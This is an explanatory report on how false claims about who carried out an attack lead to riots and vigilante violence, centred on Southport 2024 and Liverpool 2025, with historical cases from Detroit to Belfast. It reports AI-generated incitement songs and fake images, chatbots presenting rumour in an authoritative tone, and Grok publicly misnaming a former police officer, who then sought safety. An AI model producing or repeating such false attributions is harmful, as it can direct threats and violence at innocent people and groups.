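# When AI misinformation about attacks can incite real-world violence

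## How a false claim about an attack can lead to violence

When someone stabs, shoots or bombs strangers, the public wants to know who did it, but for some hours no reliable source can say. False answers that circulate in those hours have preceded riots, lynchings and threats against people who had nothing to do with the attack. Many people now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which sometimes give false answers too.

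On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three young girls with a knife in Southport, a seaside town in north-west England. According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), online posts within hours named the killer as "Ali Al-Shakati" and called him a Muslim asylum seeker. The police announced the next day that the name was wrong. That evening about 70 people left a vigil for the girls, gathered outside the town hall and moved towards a mosque, according to police evidence to MPs published by UK Parliament. The crowd there threw bricks at the mosque, though nobody inside had any connection with the killer.

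### Terms

A trigger event is a real or invented attack, death or outrage that makes a community look for someone to blame. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), a study by the fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, points out that unrest requires tensions built up over a long time as well as a trigger, though news reports often present the trigger as "the cause".

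The information void is the time after a trigger event when demand for facts exceeds what reliable sources have published. Officials may leave a void even when they know the facts. In Southport, the police had a suspect in custody, but the law restricted what they could publish about a defendant under 18. The police inspectorate also uses the term, and Rowe's *Report on police response to summer riots* quotes its advice that forces must "fill the information void with the truth".

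A false attribution is a false claim about who carried out an attack, which group they belong to, who else is to blame, or whether the attack happened.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intention of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is false information spread by someone who knows it is false. Usage of "misinformation" varies. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues use it only for falsehoods that the people spreading them believe. The Commons committee starts from a similar definition but then counts disinformation as a sub-category of misinformation, and Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy*, also uses the word as an umbrella term. The broader sense is more practical for attacks because one person can tell a lie that others repeat believing it is true, and an AI assistant that repeats it has, as Shao argues, no intent to deceive.

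### Four kinds of false attribution

The simplest error is to blame the wrong person. In September 2024 the New York Police Department circulated a photograph of Camden Lee, a teenager who had gone to a parade in Brooklyn, and wrongly accused him of a mass shooting there. Offenhartz (2025), in *A 15-year-old went to a parade in Brooklyn*, reports that death threats followed and that the family went into hiding. Even official sources, then, can be wrong. This kind of error harms the accused person and those who live with them, and it can do so even if very few people believe it, since a single person with an address can act on it.

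When a false claim blames a group rather than a real individual, the result is usually a riot or an attack on a building and the people in it. A crowd can find places associated with the group, such as mosques, shops and hotels that house asylum seekers, without knowing anyone's name. "Ali Al-Shakati" did not exist, so the anger was directed at the people he supposedly belonged with. A correction therefore has to address the claim about the group as well as the name. The police denied the name on 30 July, but they and the prosecutors decided not to release anything about the suspect's religious background, so the denial did not refute the claim about the group.

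A false claim about an attack that never happened can trigger violence, which tends to be retaliation or a first strike that feels like self-defence. In February 2025, an image made or altered with AI appeared to show a "migrant mob" with axes in a Birmingham hospital. No such incident took place, but Elon Musk shared the image and it drew more than 1.7 million views, Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report. They judged that the image had the potential to contribute to unrest, but did not trace any violence to it. *Defusing Hate* (Brown, 2016), a guide for the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, gives the example of a false rumour that a rival group is about to attack. The rumour can make violence against that group look justified, even if whoever started the rumour did not want violence.

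A false claim can also deny an attack that did happen. After a mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Australia in December 2025, a fake image showed a man who resembled Arsen Ostrovsky, one of the wounded, smiling while a woman applied fake blood to his face. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) reports that the image received more than 10 million views and fed a story that Israeli intelligence had staged the shooting. Ostrovsky received antisemitic abuse and threats. Denying an attack turns survivors and bereaved families into suspects, and it usually also accuses a group, because someone must have staged the attack.

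### From the event to the violence

These cases follow a common sequence that ends in violence. After a triggering event, someone makes a false claim before the facts are known. Enough people must then see the claim and believe it. Those who believe it need a person or thing to target. To act as a crowd, they also need a time and place to gather, while a home address is enough for a lone attacker.

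A break at any link stops that claim from leading to violence, and most false claims do break somewhere. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues offer the best count. They took 112 items that Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026, all of them known or suspected to involve AI, and asked three questions of each. Does the claim create a substantively false understanding? Do enough people believe it to produce a particular harm? Do those believers have the capacity and the motivation to act? Sixty-six of the 112 failed somewhere along the way:

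| Where the claim broke down | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only narrowly inaccurate | 17 | A fake picture of Nicolás Maduro in US custody, when he really was in US custody |
| False, but acting on it would change nothing important | 19 | A luxury car that supposedly survived the Los Angeles fires |
| Too few people believed it | 24 | A cruise ship dumping sewage, with 1.8 million views and a scornful audience |
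| Believers could not or would not act | 6 | A burning Burj Khalifa, which people in Dubai could see was not on fire |

The cruise ship case shows that an item can reach a very large audience without many people believing it. The researchers thought only two of the 112 items could trigger or justify unrest or vigilante violence: the Birmingham image and a picture of "patriots" attacking migrant boats.

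The study's sample probably overstates how often false claims matter, because fact-checkers pick claims that look worth checking. The three questions also call for judgement, so assessors can answer them differently. Only two of the items were text from a chatbot, so the study provides a good deal of evidence about fake pictures but very little about wrong answers from AI assistants.

The chain describes only one contribution to violence, which also has other causes. HMICFRS's *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*, the British police inspectorate's summary of its findings on the 2024 riots, calls the causes complex and adds that the speed and volume of online content fuelled the spread. Inspectors found no conclusive evidence that any group had planned the disorder in advance. *What the UK riots taught us about social media failure* (Manzi and Rose,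 2025) says only that the platforms' slowness in curbing false stories "may have" contributed significantly. Breaking a link in the chain therefore removes one route to a riot, but a riot may still start in another way if people in a town are angry enough.

People who work on information cannot prevent the stabbing, but they can act on the false claim, its spread and belief in it. The Dangerous Speech Project, a research group that Susan Benesch founded to study speech that precedes mass violence, lists four ways to do this: persuade people not to make the claim, limit its spread, teach audiences to recognise such claims, and answer them once they circulate. The police can also help by publishing facts early enough to reduce the information void and by putting officers outside the mosque.

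### Incitement, and claims that never mention violence

Incitement means urging people to commit violence. A plain example is the AI-generated songs Stockwell describes, which called on British citizens after Southport to "hunt down" groups associated with the killer. By contrast, The Lead's *Southport riots, two-tier policing claims rejected and an information vacuum* describes a post from just before 5 pm on the day of the attack, which claimed that an asylum seeker with the invented name had arrived in the UK by boat in 2023. Other users reposted it several thousand times. A claim like that contains no threat or instruction, and a reader could take it for news.

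A call to "hunt them down" needs a target, and the false claim about an attack provides one. Brown's definition of dangerous speech covers both outright incitement and speech that makes incitement possible by preparing an audience to accept violence. The Dangerous Speech Project's practical guide adds that such speech need not express hatred. A warning that another group is about to attack may work through fear alone, and frightened people pass it on without malice, perhaps more widely than they would pass on an insult.

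According to the same guide, it is generally impossible to say that a particular sentence caused a particular attack. People commit violence for many reasons and often do not fully understand their own, so calling speech dangerous is "an educated guess" about its likely effect. The guide treats inflammatory content and a susceptible audience as always necessary for speech to be dangerous, but other elements, such as an influential speaker, may be absent. Its framework covers speech against groups and mostly sets aside speech against individuals, so a case like Camden Lee's falls largely outside it.

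A rule against urging violence would make an AI assistant block the song but let the false name through. The sentence "police have identified the attacker as" followed by a stranger's name is worded politely and informatively, and the only thing wrong with it is that it is untrue.

### How an AI assistant answers a question about today's news

A language model learns from a very large collection of text to predict which word is likely to come next. Its training stops at a cutoff date, usually months before the public can use it. If somebody asks at noon about a stabbing that happened at ten, the model has no training data about it, but may have enough about earlier stabbings to write a fluent, baseless paragraph about this one.

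To answer properly, the assistant must look things up, a step called retrieval that users may know as a "search the web" function. The software turns the question into one or more search queries and sends them to a search engine or, in some products, a social media site. It then gives the model text from the results along with the user's question, and the model writes a summary. The model itself does not change, and the next user's question starts the process again, perhaps with different results.

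Retrieval generally makes answers more accurate, as Shao notes, though errors persist. Breaking news is difficult because during an information void there may be little to find except rumour, and a summary of rumour can read much like a summary of facts. Stockwell complains that chatbots asked about live events tend to repackage poor material in an authoritative tone when they could abstain, which means saying that they do not know or cannot confirm something instead of answering. A question can make matters worse if it contains a false premise, an untrue assumption built into its wording. For example, a user who asks "Why did the asylum seeker attack those girls?" has already assumed that the attacker was an asylum seeker.

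Where the answer appears also matters. In a private chat, only one person reads it unless they repeat it or post a screenshot. A public reply bot is an AI assistant that answers inside a public social media thread, where others can read and share the answer. Grok does this on X when a user tags it under a post. Q Radio's *Ex-police officer falsely identified by Grok in Henry Nowak arrest* reports that Christi Hill went to a safe location after Grok falsely named her as an officer in footage of a December 2025 arrest. She had left the Hampshire police in April 2024.

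A wrong answer in a private chat mainly affects whether the user believes a rumour, since they have often heard it already and want to know whether it is true. A wrong public reply can do that too, but it also spreads the rumour, and it can start a false one that no person had made. Other users can object to a public error in the same thread, and journalists and researchers can count the replies afterwards. But if an assistant gives the same wrong name in ten thousand private chats, the police and the person it named may have no way of finding out.

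## Why riots followed the Southport stabbings and not the Liverpool parade crash

Merseyside Police dealt with false claims about an attacker twice within ten months. After the Southport stabbings in July 2024, they published little about the suspect, and riots spread across England and into Northern Ireland. About two hours after a car hit a crowd in Liverpool in May 2025, they described the driver as white and British, and nobody rioted. Publishing facts quickly may prevent riots, but these two cases support that conclusion less well than they seem to.

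### Southport hour by hour

A timeline compiled by the UK Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee puts the attack at 11.47 am on 29 July, and the earliest social media post it lists is from 1.49 pm. Soon after the news broke, an anti-immigrant account called Europe Invasion wrote that the suspect was "alleged to be a Muslim immigrant", according to The Guardian's *Community leaders can help curb false claims online after attacks in UK* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment's *The Liverpool Response to Misinformation Was a Good First Step* (2025) recounts that a local man blamed a "migrant" about three hours after the attack, and that a website in India picked up his post. The invented name was on X before 5 pm. The accusation was already circulating by then, and the name added a detail that sounded like a leak from the investigation.

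Channel3Now, a website that presented itself as a news outlet, also published the name. Its account had fewer than 3,300 followers, but Full Fact (2024) thought the site's claim to be a legitimate outlet may have helped the story spread. At 7.25 pm a much larger X account, End Wokeness, repeated the name and cited Channel3Now, according to Hyphen's *Overseas X accounts that fuelled 2024 riots still targeting UK Muslims* (2025). The citation made it look as if a journalist had confirmed the name. Channel3Now later deleted the name and apologised.

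The technology committee reports that false or unfounded claims about the attacker drew 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August. An impression is one appearance of a post on a screen, so one person can account for many. People saw the invented name far less often, about 420,000 times across social media. The committee also gives the name a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion, but that figure adds up the followers of the accounts that used it, whether or not they saw the post. Most of the audience therefore probably saw the claim that the attacker was a Muslim or a migrant with no name attached. The platforms' software also promoted the name, which X listed under "Trending in the UK" and TikTok under "Others searched for", where people looking for facts would find it.

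Chief Constable Serena Kennedy told MPs, in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), that at her press conference on the evening of 29 July she described the suspect as originally from Cardiff. Within several hours, her force had confirmed that he was born there and updated the statement. The force also gave his age and the area where he lived.

About 1,000 people came to the vigil on 30 July. Police had seen calls to gather at ten locations, four of them in Southport, on three dates, and had dressed their officers for a community event. The group of about 70 set off for the mosque at 7.40 pm. Officers realised where it was heading and formed a line around the building, which had people inside. The violence began within seven minutes of the group's arrival. Rioters burned a police van and damaged homes, and 53 officers were injured, according to The News Agents' *Southport riots*.

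The next day crowds turned violent outside a Holiday Inn in Manchester and at a protest in Aldershot. In London, the Metropolitan Police sent about 550 officers to Whitehall, where protesters threw objects at them, and made 111 arrests. Rowe writes in *Midsummer riots report* that police chiefs did not mobilise nationally until 2 August and later admitted that they should have done so sooner. On 4 August rioters attacked a hotel in Rotherham that housed asylum seekers. An early count by City St George's, University of London, found that 470 people had been charged, and the government activated an emergency measure to ease prison overcrowding. Kennedy said hate crimes on Merseyside rose to about 170 that week from a usual 130.

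### Why the correct information came late, and why the riots went on

The police stayed silent partly for legal reasons. The Children and Young Persons Act 1933 barred them from naming the suspect, who was 17. The Contempt of Court Act 1981 forbids publishing material that could seriously prejudice a trial, so they could not mention his previous conviction or his referrals to Prevent, the government's counter-radicalisation programme.

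The law prevented police from releasing his name. Whether they could release his religion was less clear, and they left it out because of caution and a missed email. On the evening of 31 July, Kennedy wanted to include it in the statement announcing the charges because, she told prosecutors, streets in the UK were on fire and other chief constables needed help. A senior local prosecutor objected, and after a 90-minute argument Kennedy took it out. At 11.30 pm the prosecution service's national press team emailed to say that the religion could be included, but her staff were already downstairs preparing for the press conference and did not see the message. Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, later said that the authorities could and should have released more information. Police and prosecutors have since changed their guidance.

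The Home Affairs Committee's *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025) blamed the shortage of official facts for letting false claims spread. That is fair, but the order of events limits how much the shortage can explain. The argument over religion took place a day after the attack on the mosque. The suspect's birthplace was public before the vigil began, and it contradicted the story that he had arrived by boat in 2023. A judge allowed the media to name Axel Rudakubana on 1 August, three days before the attack on the Rotherham hotel. When an MP asked Kennedy whether fuller disclosure on 29 July might have stopped the disorder from escalating, she said she did not think she could answer.

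The facts had so little effect partly because they spread poorly on social media. X relies on Community Notes, corrections that users write and rate. Ball reports that the think tank Demos found these notes took an average of 19 hours to appear on the first day of rioting, by which time a post has usually had most of its views. A separate check of 1,060 posts from five prominent accounts found notes on only about one of them (0.1%). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, activated its crisis protocol on 5 August, a week after the stabbings.

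The grievance had also spread beyond the stabbing. Posts about migrants tripled, and accounts set up for the riots called for "mass deportation", a demand that does not depend on who killed the three girls. *When Lies Go Viral*, an academic article on the disorder, describes a loop in which false claims set off violence and people online then held up the violence as proof that they had been right. The article draws on a qualitative reading of 40 journalistic, institutional and investigative sources, so it does not measure the loop. But the idea fits the dates better than the information void does. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, some far-right accounts moved on to claiming that the government and the United Nations had arranged Muslim counter-protests to start a civil war.

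### What AI contributed in 2024

Some news reports say that AI wrote the false story about the attacker, and the headline of Rayo's *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* states it as fact. The claim comes from a February 2026 report by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), the part of the Alan Turing Institute where Stockwell works. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* quotes passages saying that whoever set up Channel3Now used a service that advertises AI-written content to people seeking "passive income", and that someone used AI to repackage articles to make them look more credible. The researchers wrote that this "suggests" a role for AI-generated misinformation with little human editing. GNET had earlier said only that the site potentially used AI.

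This evidence about how the site worked makes AI authorship of the article plausible, but a person with access to such a service can still write a post by hand, and only the site's records or the service's logs would show which happened. It is also unclear whether the site was the first to publish the name. Stockwell writes that Channel3Now originally published the false information, whereas Full Fact left open how the rumour began, and people on X were blaming a Muslim immigrant within hours of the attack. If the site copied the rumour automatically, AI's contribution was to make it look like a news report with almost no effort.

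The most likely motive for running such a site is money, which others could make too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave MPs an estimate that certain right-wing figures drew 38.9 million advertising views on X in the week after the attack, which could have brought in £27,976 a day. X, Meta and TikTok all denied profiting from the unrest.

The "hunt down" songs were made with AI. Stockwell also describes AI-generated images of white men in Union Jack T-shirts chasing men drawn as Muslim stereotypes. Lopes Buarque (2026), who analysed posts from two X accounts, argues that false images like these set off real violence. Those posts can show what was circulating, but not that the people who threw bricks had seen it. A song about hunting Muslims is also aimed at listeners who already blame Muslims, and ordinary posts had been spreading that belief since the first afternoon.

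CETaS has counted at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI played some part in spreading false or inflammatory material. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, reports that CETaS used a review of existing research, interviews with 25 experts and a simulated security incident. These are reasonable ways to find out what people did with AI after an attack, but they cannot measure how much violence AI added.

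The documented chain of events from the stabbings to the riot at the mosque involved people's posts, a website and the platforms' recommendation software, but no AI assistant. If someone had asked an assistant that night who the killer was, a web search could have returned both Channel3Now's article and the police statements. A careful answer would have given the suspect's age and his link to Cardiff, and added that the police had not named him. This would have cast doubt on the claim that the killer had arrived by boat. It would not have told the user whether the suspect was a Muslim, because no reliable source had yet reported his religion.

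### Liverpool, May 2025

On 26 May 2025 a driver struck spectators at Liverpool FC's Premier League victory parade, injuring dozens. About two hours later Merseyside Police described the suspect as a "53-year-old white British man from the Liverpool area", and quickly added that they were not treating the incident as terrorism. Councillors, emergency services and community leaders gave the public the same account.

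False claims about the driver still spread. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fuelling Hate* identified 55 false or misleading posts about him on X from the two days after the crash. They had 29 million views in total, compared with 24.7 million for the posts it examined from news outlets and official bodies. Two of the 55 carried a Community Note. The comparison of views is rough because the group campaigns against X's handling of hate speech and chose which outlets to count. It also leaves out everyone who heard the police description on television.

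Some posts alleged that the police were covering up the truth, others that the man in the car was not really white or not really 53, and others that the police had arrested a different man, from a separate incident. These rumours all disputed what the police had already said, rather than filling a gap in the facts. One explanation, from the Carnegie Endowment commentary, is that people who believe they are in a contest over the country's values treat an official correction as a move by the other side.

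The people running many of the accounts may not have held any such belief. Stockwell reports that 40 per cent of the speculation that the driver was an immigrant or asylum seeker came from inauthentic accounts, which appeared to be run for revenue from engagement. The article does not explain how these accounts were identified, and their share of views may have been different from their share of posts. If the figure is right, much of the apparent public anger was produced for money, though the other 60 per cent presumably came largely from real people. Inauthentic accounts may also have been active before the first riot. The National (2024) reported that the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism had found an account whose posts mostly called for protests in Southport on 30 July, with signs that bot networks were promoting them.

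### Whether fast disclosure prevented a riot

The best-known argument for fast disclosure comes from a CETaS analysis, co-authored by Stockwell, that compared the online reaction to the two events. It concluded that the police statement in Liverpool helped quell potential unrest by undercutting attempts to exploit the crash. It argued that the consistency of the message mattered as well as its speed, because trust in the government and the police is low and some people will believe a councillor or a community leader sooner than a police force. It also argued that the legal confusion after Southport left room for conspiracy theories.

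All this is plausible. But the researchers studied what people said online, and the step from there to what a crowd would have done is an inference. They also had only two events, which differed in nearly every respect that could matter:

| | Southport, July 2024 | Liverpool, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A teenager stabbed children at a dance class | A driver hit adults and children in a street crowd |
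| Deaths | Three girls | None |
| Who could see it | Few people outside the building | A parade crowd |
| Legal position | Suspect under 18 | Adult suspect |
| What police disclosed | Age, home area and birthplace, but not religion | Age, ethnicity and nationality |
| Next gathering | A vigil the following evening | No comparable gathering |
| False claims on X | 155 million impressions in 12 days | 29 million views in two days |

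It is difficult to credit fast disclosure for the absence of riots in Liverpool, mainly because the police were able to describe the suspect as a "white British man from the Liverpool area". That left people who wanted to blame migrants with nobody to blame, unless they decided that the police were lying. Rudakubana, the Southport attacker, was born in Cardiff and was not a Muslim, but his parents had come from Rwanda, and someone already angry about immigration could have fitted that into the same grievance. A full description within two hours would have refuted the rumour that he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat, but it is much harder to say whether it would have kept 70 people away from a mosque. A fair test of fast disclosure needs a case in which the truth matches what the angry crowd expected, and in Liverpool the truth contradicted it.

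The Southport attack also killed three small children, which would have caused grief and rage in any town, whatever the police said about the killer. The Southport vigil gave people a time and place to meet. By May 2025, anyone tempted to riot had seen the courts jail people for rioting the previous summer, and the police knew what a rumour could lead to.

View counts do not clearly explain the difference either. The Southport posts averaged about 13 million impressions a day (155 million over 12 days), and the Liverpool posts averaged 14.5 million views a day (29 million over two days). These averages don't show that the two waves were equally large, because different researchers counted in different ways and the Southport posts probably drew most of their views early on. Still, false claims about Liverpool reached an audience of millions and no riot followed. If the police statement helped,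 it did so by making the claims less believable or less useful as a reason to gather, not by preventing people from seeing them.

The police still have good reason to release facts promptly when this would not endanger a trial, because it has few drawbacks and protects people whom a rumour would otherwise accuse. Researchers could better estimate how far it prevents violence by comparing many attacks and recording how soon the police described each suspect, what they said and whether disorder followed.

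### Deprivation, distrust and earlier organising

After its inquiry, the technology committee reported "overwhelming evidence" that online activity "played a key part" in driving the violence. One of its witnesses, Ravishaan Muthiah of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, was more guarded. He called X the "message carrier" and asked whether anyone would have blamed the pigeons when pigeons carried messages. Andrew Chadwick, who studies online misinformation at Loughborough University, told Full Fact that false claims had an important role in fuelling the riots but were only one part of a complicated set of causes.

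Anti-migrant organising also contributed. Crowds had caused disorder at hotels housing asylum seekers in 2023, and there was violence in London around Armistice Day that November. Rowe reports that the police inspectorate cited both when it suggested that the risk in 2024 had been greater than the police believed. During the riots, closed groups on Telegram and WhatsApp coordinated and incited violence. People with contacts like these could respond to a rumour by arranging a time and place to gather within a day. The inspectors found no conclusive evidence of a plan made in advance, but a network can react quickly without one.

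Other accounts point to social conditions. City St George's lists the cost-of-living crisis and nationalism alongside disinformation. The Carnegie Endowment commentary adds the collapse of local news, declining social services and a decade of tabloid stories that heightened fears about migration. Hostility to the police may also have mattered, since a police denial does little to calm people who think the police lie. Rioters in Southport and Whitehall attacked officers.

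Poverty, distrust and anti-migrant networks persisted in May 2025, so on their own they cannot explain why Liverpool stayed calm. They better explain where people rioted in 2024. People across England could read the same false posts and police statements that summer, but only some places saw violence. Rotherham did and Bradford did not, a difference that the timing of a press statement on Merseyside cannot explain. In Bradford, the council, the police and local communities had spent about 20 years building ways to share information.

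## Other cases in which people were attacked over false accusations

False accusations led to killings long before the internet. In some of the cases below, people attacked the victims only because of the accusation. In others, people were already angry about a real event, and false claims made it seem worse.

### Detroit, 1943

Nearly 400,000 people moved to Detroit between 1941 and 1943 to work in its war industries. Many were Black or white Southerners, and they competed for jobs and scarce housing. In early June 1943 about 25,000 white workers at the Packard engine plant walked out because the company had promoted three Black colleagues. On Sunday 20 June, fights broke out between young Black and white people at Belle Isle, a crowded island park, and on the bridge to the mainland. White sailors joined in.

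False rumours then spread among both Black and white residents. Around midnight, a man took the microphone at the Forest Social Club, a dance hall in a Black neighbourhood, and told several hundred people that whites had thrown a Black woman and her baby off the bridge. Witnesses recalled that he introduced himself as a police sergeant. White residents heard that Black men had raped a white woman near the same bridge. Before morning, Black crowds were attacking white-owned shops and white passers-by, and white crowds were hunting Black people along Woodward Avenue.

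The riot killed 34 people, 25 of them Black, and injured 433. Police arrested about 1,800. A newspaper could not have denied the rumours before the first attacks, and many Black residents would not have trusted a denial from the police, who killed 17 of the Black victims. The announcement at the dance hall is well documented because prosecutors put the speaker on trial, but nobody has identified who started the rumour among white residents. The fighting began before either rumour spread, so the rumours probably turned a brawl into a citywide riot.

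Six weeks later, in Harlem, a white policeman shot and wounded a Black soldier named Robert Bandy. A false rumor spread that Bandy had died, and the riot that followed killed five people and injured about 400.

### Madrid and Pamplona, 2004

On 11 March 2004, three days before a general election, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Suspicion immediately fell on ETA, the Basque separatist group. This was a reasonable first guess, because ETA had killed about 800 people over the previous decades, and less than two weeks earlier police had stopped an ETA van carrying explosives towards Madrid.

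The government presented the mistaken guess as fact. Early that afternoon the interior minister, Ángel Acebes, said there was no doubt that ETA was responsible. The prime minister, José María Aznar, telephoned newspaper editors and told them the same, and that same day the United Nations Security Council passed a resolution blaming ETA.

The bombers were in fact Islamist extremists. On the first day police found evidence of this in a van, which contained detonators and a tape of Koranic verses. Acebes disclosed the find that evening but still named ETA as the main suspect. ETA denied responsibility the next day, though many Spaniards had no reason to believe it.

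In Pamplona on 13 March, a neighbour asked Ángel Berrueta, a 61-year-old baker, to put up a poster against ETA in his shop. He refused, and they quarrelled. The neighbour's husband, a police officer, then came to the bakery with their son. The son stabbed Berrueta, and the father shot him dead. A few hours later, the government announced the first arrests of Islamist suspects. Courts convicted both men of the killing.

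The link between the claim and the death is unusually close, because the quarrel was about a poster responding to the bombings. It is uncertain whether the two men would have spared Berrueta if they had known who the bombers were, since they may have hated anyone they took for an ETA sympathiser. Millions of people had marched against terrorism the day before, many of them presumably believing that ETA was guilty, but Spain saw no wave of attacks on Basques, so a claim that almost everybody believes can still lead very few people to violence.

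### Mandalay, 2014

By the summer of 2014, Myanmar had seen two years of violence between Buddhists and Muslims. The worst recent outbreak in the centre of the country, at Meiktila in March 2013, had killed more than 40 people. A nationalist movement led by Buddhist monks was urging followers to boycott Muslim shops.

Around the start of July, someone accused two Muslim brothers who owned a teashop in Mandalay of raping a Buddhist employee in an online post. Ashin Wirathu, a monk with a large following, shared the accusation on Facebook. His followers saw him as a religious authority, and he named the shop, so they knew where to go. A crowd gathered there on the evening of 1 July. Over two nights, attackers killed a Muslim man and a Buddhist man and injured about 20 other people, and the authorities imposed a curfew.

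Weeks later, after the two men had died, the authorities announced that the woman had admitted making up the rape in return for money.

The timing and the crowd's choice of target connect the post to the riot. Justice Trust, a legal rights group, argued in a 2015 report that organised outsiders had carried out much of the violence while police stood by and most residents stayed out of it. If so, the rumour may have been a pretext for people who already planned to attack Muslims. The rumour would still have mattered, because a pretext can draw in bystanders and discourage others from intervening.

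### India, 2017 to 2018

In India, WhatsApp messages warned that gangs of strangers were coming to steal children, often to sell their organs. These rumours did not follow a particular attack. The messages usually placed the gang nearby, and people received them from relatives, neighbours and local groups. In May 2017 crowds in the state of Jharkhand killed seven men. IndiaSpend, a data journalism organisation, counted 33 deaths in 69 incidents between January 2017 and early July 2018.

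One widely shared video seemed to show two men on a motorbike snatching a boy from the street. It came from a child-safety campaign in Karachi, Pakistan. Someone had cut the ending, in which the men bring the boy back and hold up a sign about how easily a child can disappear.

The deadliest incident took place on 1 July 2018 in Rainpada, a village in the Dhule district of Maharashtra. Messages about kidnappings had been circulating in the area for days. Five men from a nomadic community that traditionally lives by begging arrived by bus on market day. When one of them spoke to a young girl, people nearby took the group for kidnappers. A crowd beat the men, took them to the village council office and beat all five to death there. The few police officers who reached the village could not stop the attack. People had filmed it, and police used the footage to identify suspects, arresting 23 people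 by the next day.

The rumour had been circulating for days, but villagers had probably suspected these five men for only minutes when the beating began, which left almost no time for anyone to check who they were. Nobody had accused them by name. The messages had given villagers a description that would fit almost any stranger near a child, and the men were poor, unknown in the village and visibly from somewhere else. On the same day, in Malegaon in the neighbouring district, police rescued five people, including a small child, from a crowd that suspected them of kidnapping.

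Police in several states had already said publicly that the rumours were false. The government of Tripura, in the north-east, hired Sukanta Chakraborty to travel between villages with a loudspeaker and say so. A crowd killed him on 28 June. A Tripura minister had made the rumours more credible by claiming that the killers of a local boy had removed a kidney, which police denied.

The attackers accused their victims of kidnapping as they beat them, which is strong evidence that the rumours motivated the killings. It is harder to judge how much WhatsApp contributed, because its messages were private and researchers could not count how many people in Rainpada had received the rumour that way. Villagers could also have heard it at the market. WhatsApp nevertheless responded to the problem by limiting forwarding that month.

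### Sri Lanka, 2018

Most people in Sri Lanka are Sinhalese, and most Sinhalese are Buddhist. About a tenth of the population is Muslim. Nationalist groups had claimed for years that Muslims were plotting to outnumber the Sinhalese. Amanda Taub and Max Fisher of The New York Times reported that a false story on Facebook claimed police had seized 23,000 sterilisation pills from a Muslim pharmacist in Ampara, a town in the east.

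On 26 February 2018, a Sinhalese customer at a Muslim-owned restaurant in Ampara, Sri Lanka, found a lump in his curry and accused the staff of adding a sterilisation pill. A crowd gathered and demanded to know whether the man at the till had put it in. He spoke little Sinhala, and somebody filmed him giving an answer that sounded like yes. The crowd beat him, wrecked the restaurant and attacked the local mosque that night. The video then spread as a confession.

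The government's laboratory later reported that the lump was starch. Any doctor could have told the crowd that no known pill can permanently sterilise someone who eats it in a curry. But this might not have persuaded them, because the customer had the supposed pill on his plate and people had heard what they took for an admission.

The violence then spread to the Kandy district, in the centre of the country, but there a real attack triggered it. Four Muslim men had beaten a Sinhalese lorry driver after a traffic dispute, and he died in early March. Police had already arrested suspects when crowds around the town of Digana began burning Muslim homes, shops and mosques on 4 March. At least two people died, one of them a young Muslim man whose family home had been set alight. The government declared a state of emergency and temporarily blocked social media.

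The pill rumour clearly explains the attack in Ampara, but in Digana it was one of several causes. The driver's death would have caused anger by itself, and Sinhalese nationalists had used Facebook to call people to the area. The video from Ampara let the nationalists present a roadside killing as part of a campaign against the Sinhalese. Police later arrested some of them. Facebook apologised in 2020 for the misuse of its platform, after a human rights assessment it had commissioned.

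### Boston, 2013: the wrong man and no riot

On 15 April 2013, two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. Reddit users set up a forum to find the bombers by comparing photographs of the crowd. On the evening of 18 April, the FBI published pictures of two suspects, and some users thought one resembled Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student who had been missing for a month.

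Early the next morning, posts on Twitter claimed that Boston police had named Tripathi over their radio, and several journalists repeated the claim. Alexis Madrigal of The Atlantic later found no sign of the name in the recordings of police radio. The false attribution to police made an amateur's guess look like official news, much as Channel3Now's report did with the invented name after Southport.

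Tripathi's family received many abusive messages and took down the Facebook page they were using to look for him. On 23 April a Brown University rowing coach spotted his body in the water at Providence, Rhode Island. He had probably died before the bombing. A Reddit manager apologised publicly.

Nobody attacked the family, and several things may explain why. News organisations reported the names of the real suspects, Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, within hours. The authorities had asked people in and around Boston to stay indoors during the manhunt, which made it harder for a crowd to gather. The accused man was also missing, and even his family could not find him. The outcome might have been worse if he had had a known address and the correction had been slower.

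### Belfast, 2026: false claims on top of true ones

The comparison between Southport and Liverpool did not show what effect fast disclosure can have when the truth about a suspect matches what an angry crowd expects. Belfast is such a case. At about 10.30 pm on Monday 8 June 2026, a man with a knife attacked Stephen Ogilvie, who is in his forties, in the north of the city. Ogilvie lost an eye. Bystanders, one with a hurling stick, fought the attacker off, and police made an arrest at the scene.

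Police charged Hadi Alodid, a 30-year-old Sudanese man, with attempted murder. He was living in the UK legally as a refugee, though some accounts call him an asylum seeker. *Falsehoods spread in aftermath of Belfast knife attack* (Atkinson, 2026) reports that he claimed asylum in February 2023 and received five years' permission to stay that September.

Racist riots had already broken out in Northern Ireland in August 2024 and June 2025. The region's commissioner for victims of crime called them part of "a disturbing pattern of violence and intimidation", according to The Detail's *Stormont officials privately warn of 'permacrisis' of racist unrest*. The 2025 riots began in Ballymena after prosecutors charged two 14-year-old Roma boys with attempted rape. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. Twasul Mohammed, a Sudanese refugee who helped families after the Belfast riot, said that "we knew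 this would be coming" as soon as the stabbing happened, according to PBS's *What to know about the stabbing that set off fiery riots*.

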